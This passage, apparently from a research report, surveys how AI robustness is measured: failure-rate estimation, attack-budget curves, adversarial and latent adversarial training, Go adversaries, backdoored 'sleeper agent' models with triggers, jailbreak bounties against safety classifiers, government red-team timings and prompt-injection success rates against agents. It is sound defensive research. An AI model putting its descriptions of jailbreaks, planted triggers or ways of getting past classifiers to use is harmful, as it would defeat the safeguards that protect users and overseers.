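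Another method estimates the failure rate without searching for a failing input. It records the model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally, just before the model picks a token. It splits each record into two parts that are uncorrelated across the sample, then combines every first part with every second part. This turns about 65,000 records into 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimated rate is the share of these that would make the model choose the target. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, which can be false even if they are uncorrelated.

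In Wu and Hilton's comparison, importance sampling was more accurate than recombining activations, and both were better than random sampling. But before scoring each method, they adjusted its estimates with a formula fitted to the true frequencies. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that a tester wouldn't know the true frequencies, so couldn't make this adjustment. They found that without it, importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while recombining activations tended to overestimate.

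Parulekar and Liu's own method applies multilevel splitting to activations, which, unlike words, can change by small amounts. It fits a smooth distribution to activations recorded on random strings, then moves step by step towards activations that would produce the target. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, it was the most accurate method on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with recombination on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more than overestimates, recombination did better because it usually overestimated.

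None of these estimates is very precise for a single token. The spread of errors in Parulekar and Liu's comparison corresponds to a factor of about 4 in the best cases and over 1,000 in the worst. Splitting the activations also gives only a rate and no failing input, and there may be no text that would cause the activations it reaches.

#### What a rate without a failing input is good for

Wu and Hilton also give hash functions as a case where a tester can estimate the failure rate even though no search would find a failing input. Such an estimate could still warn a developer of the danger.

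Estimating failure rates might also offer an alternative to adversarial training. Wu and Hilton suggest training a model to lower its own estimated failure rate. If the estimate comes from importance sampling, this is essentially adversarial training, because the estimate depends on failing inputs that the search has found. If it comes from activations, training could reduce failures that nobody has found. This remains a proposal, and it would work only if the model became safer rather than just learning to produce activations that make the estimate too low.

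#### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

Jones and colleagues worked with realistic queries and much larger models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They measured the elicitation probability, p, of each query in a small test set and used only the ten riskiest queries to forecast the highest probability in a much larger set. To make the forecast, they fitted a straight line relating the logarithm of the number of queries to −log(−log p), then extended the line.

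For example, suppose the riskiest query in a typical set of 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest in a typical set of 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁴. The magnitude of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. On this model, it shrinks by a third with every tenfold increase in queries, to about 2.7 for 10,000 queries and 1.8 for 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 queries would then elicit the behaviour about once in 60 attempts, compared with once in 10,000 for the riskiest query in the 1,000-query test.

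In misuse tests, Jones and colleagues used sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. The forecasts underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries. They don't identify which query will cause a failure, but a developer can examine the riskiest queries in the test set for clues.

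Other work from 2026 extends rare-event methods to whole answers. Parulekar and Liu describe a method by Rico Angell and colleagues that estimates how often a model would give a harmful answer to one fixed query. The method creates an unsafe version of the model by altering its activations, samples answers from that version, and reweights them to match the original model. This resembles learning from weaker driving agents, and it produces a rate and examples of harmful answers. Parulekar and Liu report that it needs substantially fewer samples than random sampling. They also cite Jake Dorman and colleagues, who sample whole answers by repeatedly modifying them towards the rare behaviour.

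### Attackers who leave the assumed distribution

A guided search can show that failures are easy to find. If a program makes a driving agent crash after five episodes, an attacker with the same records and simulator can too. A search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence that failures are hard to find, because an attacker may use inputs that the search did not cover. Uesato and colleagues tested only tracks and poses from the usual distribution, and Jones and colleagues assumed that attackers would send the same kinds of query in deployment as in the test and would not adapt.

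Webb and colleagues warn that their method may be unsuitable against a deliberate adversary. Their program stops once the estimated failure rate falls below a chosen limit, and the failures an adversary would use may be rarer than that, or even have zero probability under the tester's distribution.

An input can have a negligible probability and still take an attacker almost no effort to use. The models in Wu and Hilton's experiments have a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. If a tester draws 20 tokens uniformly at random, a particular string comes up about once in 10⁹⁴ draws. A single string that makes the model fail would therefore have no visible effect on the failure rate, but someone who has seen it on a website can paste it in.

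Wu and Hilton propose a partial remedy when discussing how to detect a model that behaves well only when its input looks like a test. A tester could use a distribution wide enough to give some probability to every input the model might receive in deployment, and then estimate the probability of a catastrophic output. They note that the definition of a catastrophe would have to be strict enough that random text could not make the model produce one by accident.

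Failure rates under such a wide distribution could be far smaller than one in a billion, the lowest rate that Wu and Hilton or Parulekar and Liu tested. Both pairs tested only single-token outputs from models with at most four layers. Even an accurate estimate would not show how long an attack takes, because the rate depends on how the tester chose to spread probability over possible inputs.

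## What automated attacks on adversarially trained models show

With an automated attack, a tester can count exactly how many queries or how much computation each failure took, and can run the same attack on a model before and after adversarial training. Redwood needed two weeks of contractors' time to get one average for each classifier. A tester using a program can measure the attack's success rate at many query or compute budgets and plot the results as a curve.

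### Success against attack budget

The basic plot shows the share of inputs on which the attack succeeds (vertical axis) against the attack budget (horizontal axis), which is the most queries or computation the attacker may use on one input. To measure how much a defence increased the budget needed, the tester draws one curve for the undefended model and one for the defended model, picks a success rate, and divides the defended model's budget at that rate by the undefended model's. If a 50% success rate takes 100 queries without the defence and 400 with it, the defence increased the budget needed fourfold.

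Many evaluations report success at only one budget. The invented figures below show how misleading this can be.

| Queries allowed per input | Success, undefended | Success, defended |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 0.02% |
| 100 | 50% | 0.4% |
| 200 | 94% | 6% |
| 400 | 99.6% | 50% |
| 800 | 99.98% | 94% |

After adversarial training, an attacker who can make four times as many queries succeeds as often as before, whichever row of the table we start from. A tester who allows 200 queries may still think the problem is nearly solved, because success falls from 94% to 6%. With 100 queries the defence looks even better, since success falls more than a hundredfold.

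The size of the illusion depends on how steep the curves are. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, described their curves with straight lines of the form

log₁₀(s / (1 − s)) = a × log₁₀(B) + b,

where s is the success rate, B is the computation spent on the attack, and a is the steepness. Suppose a defence multiplies the necessary budget by k and leaves a unchanged. At any fixed budget it then divides the odds of success, s/(1 − s), by k^a, so

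k = (odds without the defence / odds with it)^(1/a).

In the table, a is 4. At 200 queries, the attacker's odds of success are about 16 without the defence and 1/16 with it. The ratio is 256, and the fourth root of 256 is 4, so the attacker needs about 4 times the budget to succeed as often against the defence. When the curve is flat, it is easy to underestimate the defence instead. If a were 0.5, a fall in the success rate from 76% to 24% would look modest, but it would mean that the attacker needed 100 times the budget.

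The curve also gives the number of queries needed to find a failure. An attacker who uses the full budget B on each input needs an average of B/s queries per failing input. The lowest value in any row is 200 queries for the model without the defence and 800 for the model with it. While success is still rare, B/s falls as the budget grows if a is above 1, so an attacker needs fewer queries per failure by persisting with one input. If a is below 1, short attempts on many inputs take fewer queries.

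Limited attack budgets have also given misleading results in tests of real models. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compares attacks on a retriever, a model that scores how well a text matches a search query, before and after adversarial training. Adversarial training seemed to reduce attack success much more when attacks had the smaller of two budgets than when they had the larger one, which allowed up to 16 times as many candidate texts.

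Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, directly measured the average computation an attack uses by the time it has succeeded on half of 200 harmful requests. In one comparison, they tested Qwen3-4B, a small chat model, against a version with additional safety training by reinforcement learning. One attack used a second language model to keep rewriting the request. With the additional training, this attack's success rate within ten queries fell from 98% to 75%, but the computation needed to reach 50% rose only 1.4-fold. This safety training isn't the same as adversarial training, but the result shows that an attack's success rate can fall clearly while the computation it needs rises by only a small factor.

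### How the costs of attack and training grow

Howe and colleagues made classifiers from two families of language models, Pythia and Qwen2.5. The classifiers they trained adversarially had between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters. The tasks included recognising spam and judging which of two conversations with an assistant was less harmful. In each round of training, a program attacked the current classifier to produce 200 new examples. It used the classifier's gradients to choose a short string of tokens to add to the end of each text. The classifier then trained on 1,000 examples, some attacked and some ordinary.

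Five rounds of adversarial training reduced the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20% on several tasks, and further rounds consistently reduced it to below 5%. Accuracy on ordinary texts usually stayed the same or improved. This resembles Redwood's result, but Howe and colleagues measured accuracy on only 500 texts, which is enough to detect a change of a few percentage points but too few to measure the much lower failure rates Redwood was interested in.

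For spam, an attack that used a millionth of the computation spent on a Pythia model's original training succeeded half the time. After adversarial training that used a hundred-thousandth of the original training computation, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time. The odds of success fell at least ninefold, which implies a cost factor of at least 9 if the steepness a is 1, or at least 3 if a is 2.

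At that budget, one attack attempt cost a tenth as much as the entire adversarial training, and fewer than one attempt in ten succeeded. Each failing input therefore cost the attacker, on average, roughly as much as the training or more. A different budget might have lowered the cost per failure.

The defender's position gets worse as both sides use more computation. Howe and colleagues plotted the computation an attacker needed for a 2% success rate against the computation the defender used for adversarial training, on logarithmic axes. A slope of 1 would mean that doubling the training computation doubles the computation the attacker needs. Every model they studied had a slope below 1. If the slope were 0.5, for example, a defender who used 100 times as much computation would increase the computation the attacker needs by only 10 times.

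Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach a given level of robustness, which supports Ziegler's expectation that they would learn more from each example. They still needed more computation overall, because each round took more. As models grew, the computation needed for a successful attack rose relative to the computation used in training. Extrapolating from this, Howe and colleagues suggest that if the trend continues, attacking sufficiently large models could eventually take more computation than training them adversarially. Before adversarial training, size alone did not guarantee robustness. On the spam task, one Pythia model was easier to attack than another with a fiftieth as many parameters.

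### Attacks unlike the one used in training

These figures are for the attack that produced the training data. Howe and colleagues found that the gains persisted when they doubled the number of steps this attack could take, and when they used a different, weaker attack that added its string in the same place.

When the researchers moved the attack string to nine-tenths of the way through the text, the larger models kept most of their protection, while the smaller ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When the string came at the beginning, adversarial training did not reliably protect any model. A person would hardly notice the difference between these attacks, since all of them insert a few words of gibberish.

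In another test, Howe and colleagues trained models against strings of random tokens and then attacked them with the gradient method. For small models, the attack's success rate fell from above 95% to below 75%. Larger models benefited less from the training. The researchers suspect that the small models had learned a simple rule for spotting unexpected endings, much as Redwood suspected its classifier of learning the telltale signs of an attack.

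*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo et al., 2024) reports results for Llama-2 7B, a chat model, after adversarial training against a gradient attack. That attack's success rate fell from 16.8% to 0.7%, a 24-fold reduction. Another attack, which was not used in training and has a second language model rewrite the request, fell from 17.7% to 6.5%, less than a threefold reduction. Both attacks were run at fixed settings, so the results don't show how many times more effort it takes to find a failure after training. The figures are also uncertain because an automatic grader decided which attacks had worked, and the researchers estimated that in some cases most of the successes it reported were false.

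#### Attacking the model's internal state

Latent adversarial training is meant to close this gap. The trainer changes the model's activations partway through its computation, rather than searching for harmful inputs, and trains the model to behave well anyway. This may help because a failure that is hard to cause by choosing words may be easy to cause by changing activations. Some of the changed activations may not correspond to any possible text, so some of the training may be against failures that no input could cause.

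Sheshadri and colleagues compared a chat model, Llama-3 8B, with two retrained versions. One was retrained only to refuse harmful requests. The other was also trained against changes to its activations and to the vectors that represent its input words.

| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | With latent training added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another model rewrites the request | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
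| Attacker supplies the start of the answer | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Gradient attack | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |

Neither version had trained on any of these three attacks. On Llama-2, latent training also matched or beat training against the gradient attack on all but one measure, using less than 1/700 of the computation. Nobody measured how much more computation an attacker would need. The researchers found the Llama-3 version relatively difficult to break by hand, though they still managed it.

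In an earlier study, *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) applied a similar method to Redwood's data. They trained the same type of classifier on Redwood's initial stories and tested it on attacks that Redwood's contractors had written. None of their classifiers had seen such attacks in training. Over a range of trade-offs between performance on ordinary and attacked texts, latent adversarial training gave about a 1% greater improvement than adversarial training on the word vectors alone.

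This gain is small and hard to compare with Redwood's doubling. Casper and colleagues measured how well the classifier ranks injurious texts above harmless ones, averaged over all thresholds. Redwood used only a very low threshold, where a classifier can improve a lot, or get worse, with little effect on that average.

In their experiment on photographs, they trained versions of a network against small pixel changes and then tested them with 18 other kinds of attack. Most of these versions were more vulnerable to the other attacks than the network had been before adversarial training.

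### When the attacker can choose the attack

A defence can increase the computation that one attack needs but leave another that needs less. Ehghaghi and colleagues measured this in Tülu 3, a family of 8-billion-parameter models that its developers released at several stages of training. The table shows the computation needed for 50% success, in trillions of arithmetic operations, at each stage from the base model to the finished one.

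| Training stage | Gradient attack | Rewriting by another model | Fixed templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 59 | 11 | 9 |
| Trained on example answers | not reached | not reached | 52 |
| Trained on preferences | 521 | 80 | 41 |
| Trained on checkable tasks | 504 | 72 | 26 |

Between the first and last stages of training, the effort required rose 8.5-fold for the gradient attack and 6.5-fold for the rewriting attack. An attacker free to choose among the attacks would use templates at both stages, and the effort required for those rose only 2.8-fold. The last two stages of training also undid half of the protection against templates.

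Extra safety training made the Qwen3-4B model more vulnerable to the gradient attack, which succeeded within ten steps on 36% of requests before the training and 67% after it. The same training made both lower-effort attacks slightly harder. The effort needed to attack a single model also varied up to about fivefold between categories of harm, so an average over all requests may not describe the category a developer worries about most.

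The absolute operation counts are probably too low. By Ehghaghi and colleagues' formula, running the judge model once would take around 30 trillion operations, more than they report for an entire successful template attack on the base model. If they left out the judging, the ratios still describe the rest of the attack.

The measured difficulty of an attack also depends on whether it is counted in computation or queries. The gradient attack needed 20 times as much computation against the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 as against the half-billion-parameter version. Most of that increase came from the size of the model, since a model 14 times larger needs about 14 times as much computation for each step. Someone attacking a model through a company's website doesn't pay for that computation and would care more about the number of queries.

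### Attacks designed against a particular defence

An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs or adjusts for the defence being tested. Researchers on image classifiers came to insist on adaptive attacks after many published defences proved to work only against weak ones. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues re-tested several of these defences in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018). On a set of small photographs, one defence had kept 75% accuracy under its original attack, but a stronger attack reduced this to under 10%. Another defence, tested on larger photographs, fell from 75% to zero.

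They explained this with what they called obscurity, the difference between a model's true worst-case risk and the risk that a particular attack reveals. Adversarial training was the exception among the defences they tested. The adversarially trained model's accuracy under attack had been 47%, and the stronger search hardly lowered it.

Ehghaghi and colleagues report that Nasr and others (2025) broke 12 recently published defences for language models with adaptive attacks that succeeded more than 90% of the time. The original evaluations of these defences had found attack success rates near zero.

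### Go programs and newly trained opponents

The board game Go allows a very thorough adaptive test, because a researcher can train a new program to beat the defended one. In 2023, Tony Wang and colleagues trained such an opponent against KataGo, a program that plays far better than any human. The opponent won 97% of its games by getting KataGo to misjudge a ring-shaped group of stones, though it otherwise played so badly that amateurs could beat it.

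Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether adversarial training could protect KataGo from this attack. KataGo's developer had already begun training it with a few games in every thousand that started from positions like those in the attack. After a year of this training, KataGo never lost to the original opponent. The researchers also trained their own version of KataGo over nine rounds, alternately improving the defender and the attacker. They then trained new opponents against both versions of KataGo.

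The table gives computation in days on one graphics processor, including the time spent training any earlier opponent that the new one started from. The results also depend on how many positions KataGo examines before each move, because it plays better when it examines more.

| Program attacked | Positions searched per move | Opponent's training (days) | Opponent's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo before adversarial training | 4,096 | 2,223 | 97% |
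| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 1,865 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 4,476 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | 3,671 | 75% |
| Nine-round version | 512 | 1,401 | 81% |
| Nine-round version | 4,096 | 1,401 | 4% |
| Nine-round version | 4,096 | 7,337 | 59% |

The defences worked very well against the attacks used in training, and after nine rounds of adversarial training KataGo usually beat all the earlier attackers. Against new opponents, the defences at most increased the computation needed to win, and the effect depended on how many positions KataGo searched per move. When the nine-round version searched 256 positions, a new opponent was winning over 60% of games after about 500 days of computation, less than the original opponent had needed to learn to exploit the original KataGo. At 4,096 positions, the same opponent's win rate stalled at 4%. Another opponent did win at that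 setting, but it had used 3.3 times as much computation as the original opponent.

Even that factor is hard to interpret. The strongest opponent's 7,337 days include training against every intermediate version of the defender, which someone attacking only the final version might not have needed. Tseng and colleagues define a program's robustness as the least computation that could train an opponent to beat it at a chosen rate. They point out that experiments can only give an upper limit on this number, because another way of training the opponent may take less computation.

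The computation an attack needs also depends on what the attacker already has. The opponent that beat the May 2024 KataGo was adapted from an earlier one that had already used 3,378 days of computation. Adapting it took only about 290 more days, under 1% of the computation that had gone into KataGo. A developer who reported only the total of 3,671 days would be giving a figure more than ten times what an attacker who already had the earlier opponent needed.

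Almost all the new opponents used variations of the ring-shaped group. The differences are slight to a human player, and an amateur can defend against all of them. The programs evidently learned to handle particular shapes without learning the general idea. In the nine-round training, finding new variations took 18 times as much computation as teaching the defender to beat them. One opponent exploited an entirely different weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason.

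Adversarial training made KataGo harder to exploit but weaker at ordinary play. With equal search, the original version beat the version trained for nine rounds in 66% of games. Tseng and colleagues had accepted some loss of strength in return for robustness. A developer who judged the two versions by their normal play would have chosen the one that was easier to exploit, although losing to a strong opponent is not the same as failing on a random input.

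### Training a model that has a hidden trigger

A model with a backdoor is an even less favourable case. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to behave harmfully when the prompt indicated that the year was 2024. They found that adversarial training could teach a model to recognise its trigger better without removing the harmful behaviour.

Suppose a model misbehaves on every prompt that contains a trigger, and also on some prompts that merely resemble it. People who don't know the trigger find some of the similar prompts and add them to the training data with safe answers. The model can satisfy this training by distinguishing the real trigger from the imitations more accurately. Attackers then need much longer to find a failure and random tests find fewer, but the model behaves just as badly as before when the trigger appears, which happens without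 anyone searching for it if the trigger is a date.

Casper and colleagues also saw planted triggers become stronger in Llama-2 7B. Depending on the settings, this happened with ordinary adversarial training, latent adversarial training, and even random changes to the activations, so some of the effect may come from further training in general. The best method for removing the triggers depended on the training data.

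Sheshadri and colleagues offer their version of latent training as an answer to Hubinger's result. Nobody has to find the trigger, because the trainer produces the harmful behaviour by changing the model's activations directly. They tested it on five models in which Javier Rando and colleagues had planted trigger phrases, and scored the answers with a separate model that gives safer answers higher scores. For one phrase, the average score with the trigger present was −10.1 at first, −4.3 after ordinary safety training and 2.5 after latent training.

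Sheshadri and colleagues describe the backdoors as removed in all five models, but some effect remained. After latent training, the average score was 0.0 with the phrase "ILoveAppleJuice" and 3.9 without the phrase. The trainers also knew roughly what the harmful behaviour was, but a developer worried about an unknown backdoor might not know this. The models were different from Hubinger's and had fixed phrases as triggers, so the result doesn't show that latent training would have removed a trigger based on the date.

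## What red-teaming of deployed safety classifiers shows

AI companies now run safety classifiers on real conversations and pay people to try to get past them, a practice called red-teaming. A jailbreak is an attack that makes a model give an answer its developer meant to block. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, single methods that work on most or all of the harmful questions in a subject such as chemical weapons. Finding one may take a long time, but an attacker can then use it to produce more failing inputs with almost no effort.

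### A bounty, a fixed set of attacks and a public trial

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the filters that Anthropic built for its Claude models. One classifier reads the user's input. Another scores the answer as the model writes it and cuts the answer off if the score passes a threshold. The training data starts from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model writes examples for every entry on the list, and other programs translate, paraphrase or disguise them. A model also writes new attacks for the training set based on descriptions of known jailbreaks, so part of the method is adversarial training. Anthropic had earlier tried training the chatbot itself on successful attacks, but what the chatbot learned did not reliably carry over to new settings, for example from ordinary text to computer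 code.

Anthropic first tested a prototype with a bounty programme. It invited 405 people, of whom about 183 actively took part, over two months according to Anthropic's own summary, *Constitutional Classifiers*. Participants could earn up to $15,000 for getting answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if an automatic grader found that it had at least half as much relevant detail as answers from a model without safeguards. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions.

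If every hour had the same chance of success, the rule of three would put the average time needed to find a universal jailbreak above about 1,570 hours. But the active participants averaged 26 hours each. If an attacker needs 100 hours to learn the system well enough to break it, a bounty in which hardly anyone works that long will probably find nothing, even with many participants.

Sharma and colleagues ran a random tenth of the participants' prompts against different versions of the system. With only Claude's ordinary safety training, 14% succeeded, compared with 0.5% with both classifiers, a 28-fold reduction. Nobody ran the same bounty without the classifiers, so we can't calculate how much the classifiers increased the hours an attacker needs. The increase must have been large, because several published universal jailbreaks work on models without classifiers, and an attacker can look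 one up.

The prototype achieved this with very strict thresholds, and it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for a usable chatbot. Anthropic therefore built a second version, aimed only at chemical weapons, with a longer list of permitted content, recalibrated thresholds and more ways of disguising the training examples. The new classifiers cut attack success on a held-out set of automatically generated jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%, and added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on ordinary traffic.

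Anthropic then invited the public to attack a demonstration, apparently of this second version. It ran from 3 to 10 February 2025, according to The Decoder (2025), and VentureBeat reported that attackers had to pass eight levels with one jailbreak. An unofficial summary of Anthropic's results, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers*, reports 339 active attackers and over 300,000 interactions. The system withstood the attacks for five days, but four people eventually passed all eight levels, one of them with what Anthropic judged to be a true universal jailbreak.

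| Version | Success on fixed attacks, without and with classifiers | Refusals of ordinary traffic | Live attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | 14% and 0.5% | about 44% in total | No universal jailbreak in about 4,720 hours |
| Second version | 86% and under 5% | 0.38 points added | One universal jailbreak in over 300,000 interactions |

The two fixed sets contain different attacks, so the 0.5% and 5% figures are not comparable. Sharma and colleagues made one direct comparison by retraining the improved classifiers to cover the prototype's subjects and testing them on the prompts from the bounty. The improved classifiers let fewer attacks through than the prototype had and refused only 1.74% of traffic. The newer method looked better in every way on fixed attacks, yet people broke the newer system within days after failing to break the prototype in two months.

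One reason is that participants had written those prompts to beat the prototype. Redwood's trial showed that an attack written against one classifier often fails against another that is no harder to beat. The looser thresholds are another likely reason. The comparison shows that a developer can't infer how hard a classifier is to break from its success on old attacks. It doesn't prove that the second version was easier to break, because the trials also differed in their subject, questions, rules and number of attackers.

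#### What counted as a failure

The bounty's best reports mostly exploited the grader. Some got high scores by making the model write very long answers, which covered many of the grader's points but weren't much use to anyone trying to build a weapon. One report seemed to describe a universal jailbreak, but the team found that the classifier had correctly signaled a stop and a programming error had let the model keep writing, so a user would still have received the harmful text.

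Counting only universal jailbreaks can also hide failures. Willison (2025) was disappointed by the goal of finding a universal jailbreak, because a jailbreak that answered only some of the questions would still have revealed a concerning gap. Nine reports contained answers to more than six of the ten questions at the half-detail standard. At a stricter standard, which required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, the most successful participant got answers to six questions across all of their reports.

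Sharma and colleagues reply that a weapon takes many steps, and a novice needs reliable help with nearly all of them. If an attacker needs a detailed answer at every step and has a 60% chance of getting each one, the chance of completing ten steps is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. This assumes the steps are independent and equally hard. Difficulty varied widely in the bounty, where only four reports answered the most resistant question and over 30 answered the easiest. An attacker may also already know some steps or find them elsewhere.

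### The 2026 classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four later systems by the number of high-risk vulnerabilities that paid attackers found. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| System | Attackers' queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries per vulnerability | Ordinary traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
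|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 53,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 113,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage exchange classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 114,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Production system | 198,000 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The first system is Anthropic's reimplementation of the 2025 design. Its output classifier did not receive the user's question, so it could miss harmful answers whose meaning depended on it. An exchange classifier reads the question and answer together. The two-stage version saves money by having a small model check everything and pass only suspicious conversations to a larger one. In the production system, the first check is a probe, a simple formula applied to the numbers that Claude already computes while writing its answer. If the probe's score is high enough, a separate classifier reads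 the conversation, and the system combines the two scores.

Finding a high-risk vulnerability took nearly four times as many queries in the production system as in the first one, but the production figure rests on a single discovery, which is very weak evidence. That discovery is compatible with any average between about 36,000 and 7.8 million queries per vulnerability, a range that includes the first system's 53,000. If the two systems were equally robust, a difference at least this large in the production system's favour would still occur about 15% of the time.

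The published hours are even harder to compare. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system, and the person who found its one high-risk vulnerability reported spending 30 hours. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this is the longest minimum discovery time of the four systems, but the fastest of thirteen discoveries will usually be faster than a single discovery, even if the systems are equally hard to break. Counting unsuccessful attackers' time too, as Redwood did, gives 1,736 hours per vulnerability, although with one success the true average could be as low as about 310.

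Attackers found four methods that got the first system to answer all eight questions, after 27 hours on average. They found one for the exchange system, after 100 hours, and none for the other two. But experts outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, with substantial effort and automated tools, according to a footnote by Cunningham and colleagues. The bounty results alone would have suggested that nobody could. People who find a jailbreak may also keep it secret or sell it, in which case no count includes it.

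#### Changes in the bounty

Anthropic changed the rules before testing the last two systems. It raised the top reward to $35,000 and cut the payment for attacks that answered fewer questions. An attack that answers six of eight questions counts as high-risk, so the lower payment may have led people to report fewer such attacks. Anthropic also stopped counting queries against participants' credits. If people sent more queries per idea as a result, the number of vulnerabilities per query would fall even if the classifiers hadn't improved. Other changes made the attackers' work easier, such as giving them sample questions with the grading criteria. Anthropic also replaced four of the eight target questions, which may have changed the difficulty, since some questions in the 2025 bounty were many times harder than others.

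#### Training data, thresholds and architecture

Cunningham and colleagues set the main thresholds of the first three systems so that each would refuse about 0.1% of conversations in a public collection of chatbot logs. As with Redwood's matched thresholds, this makes it unlikely that the exchange classifier did better just by blocking more. The exchange classifier also used the same kind of training data as the first system, so the remaining explanations are that it evaluated the question and answer together, which the team credits, and that a larger model checked the answers. The later systems changed both the underlying models and the architecture, so the effects of the two changes can't be separated.

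Most of the fall in refusals came before the new architecture. Cunningham and colleagues contrast the production system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues had reported, but Cunningham's own version of the 2025 design had a rate of only 0.073%. The earlier reduction presumably came from better training data and thresholds, although the systems also covered somewhat different subjects.

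Sharma and colleagues tested the effect of training more directly. They held the false positive rate constant and varied one thing at a time. Larger classifiers, more training data and more kinds of disguise generally improved detection of jailbreaks. But the attacks were fixed, so we don't know how many more hours an attacker would have needed after any of these changes.

### Expert time at the UK AI Security Institute

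The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has its own experts attack many developers' safeguards. In 2024 it tested four language models, which gave harmful responses 90% to 100% of the time when the researchers tried the same attack patterns five times in a row, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find*.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart, between 2024 and 2025. AISI's experts needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier system and over 7 hours in the later one, which AISI describes as about 40 times as much effort. AISI attributes this kind of progress to added safety training, classifiers that monitor conversations, and faster repair of known jailbreaks, but doesn't separate their effects.

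The two times cover different kinds of work. Against the first system, the experts found and applied a publicly known vulnerability, and the 10 minutes don't include the time someone else had spent discovering it. Against the second, they had to invent a new jailbreak. If someone published that jailbreak and the developer didn't fix the flaw, the second system might also take 10 minutes to break.

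If each figure comes from one search with a constant chance of success, a 40-fold ratio is compatible with a true difference anywhere from almost none to more than a thousandfold. The switch from copying a known attack to inventing a new one makes a real improvement much more believable than it would be from the numbers alone.

AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, including those with the strongest defences, but the effort required varied greatly. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk, the leader of AISI's red team said that some developers' latest models took about 30 minutes to break and others about five hours. AISI also reports that the same model can be much harder to jailbreak for biological questions than for other subjects, because developers often build classifiers for only one kind of misuse. Models with public weights are especially easy to attack because anyone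 running one can switch off its classifiers.

More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. Among the models in a public competition, scores on a science test explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. AISI concluded that the strength of a safeguard depends mostly on how much effort the developer puts into it.

#### What an hour of attack buys in 2026

In 2026 AISI tested the safeguards meant to stop OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from helping with cyberattacks. The Decoder reported that AISI's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. According to Penligent, a security vendor, OpenAI wrote in its documentation for the next model, GPT-5.6, that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing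 before launch, some within hours.

Six hours is about the same as the 7 hours of the earlier biological test. Safeguards may still be improving, because the subject was different and attackers' tools have improved as well. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes AISI staff using their own program to send thousands of automated prompts to a model that had refused them. Some participants in Anthropic's 2025 bounty had already used other language models to develop their attacks.

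As in Redwood's trials, attack times are comparable only when testers use the same tools, so testers would need to attack an older safeguard again with current tools. A fall from 7 hours to 2 on the unchanged safeguard would show how much less time attackers now need. None of the published comparisons includes this check.

### Success after repeated attempts

Developers also measure attacks on AI agents, which are models that read emails and web pages and act on a user's behalf. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in that material to make the agent do something its user did not ask for. The tests measure the whole system, including the model's own training, and some measure how often an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts.

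If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The table compares this formula with published results for several versions of Claude. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The Opus 4.6 figures, which are without added safeguards, come from VentureBeat. The other two sets come from the system card quoted in Schneier (2026), *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*.

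| Model | Success in 1 attempt | Attempts (k) | Measured success within k attempts | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99.2% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a computer screen | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | over 99.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7.2% |
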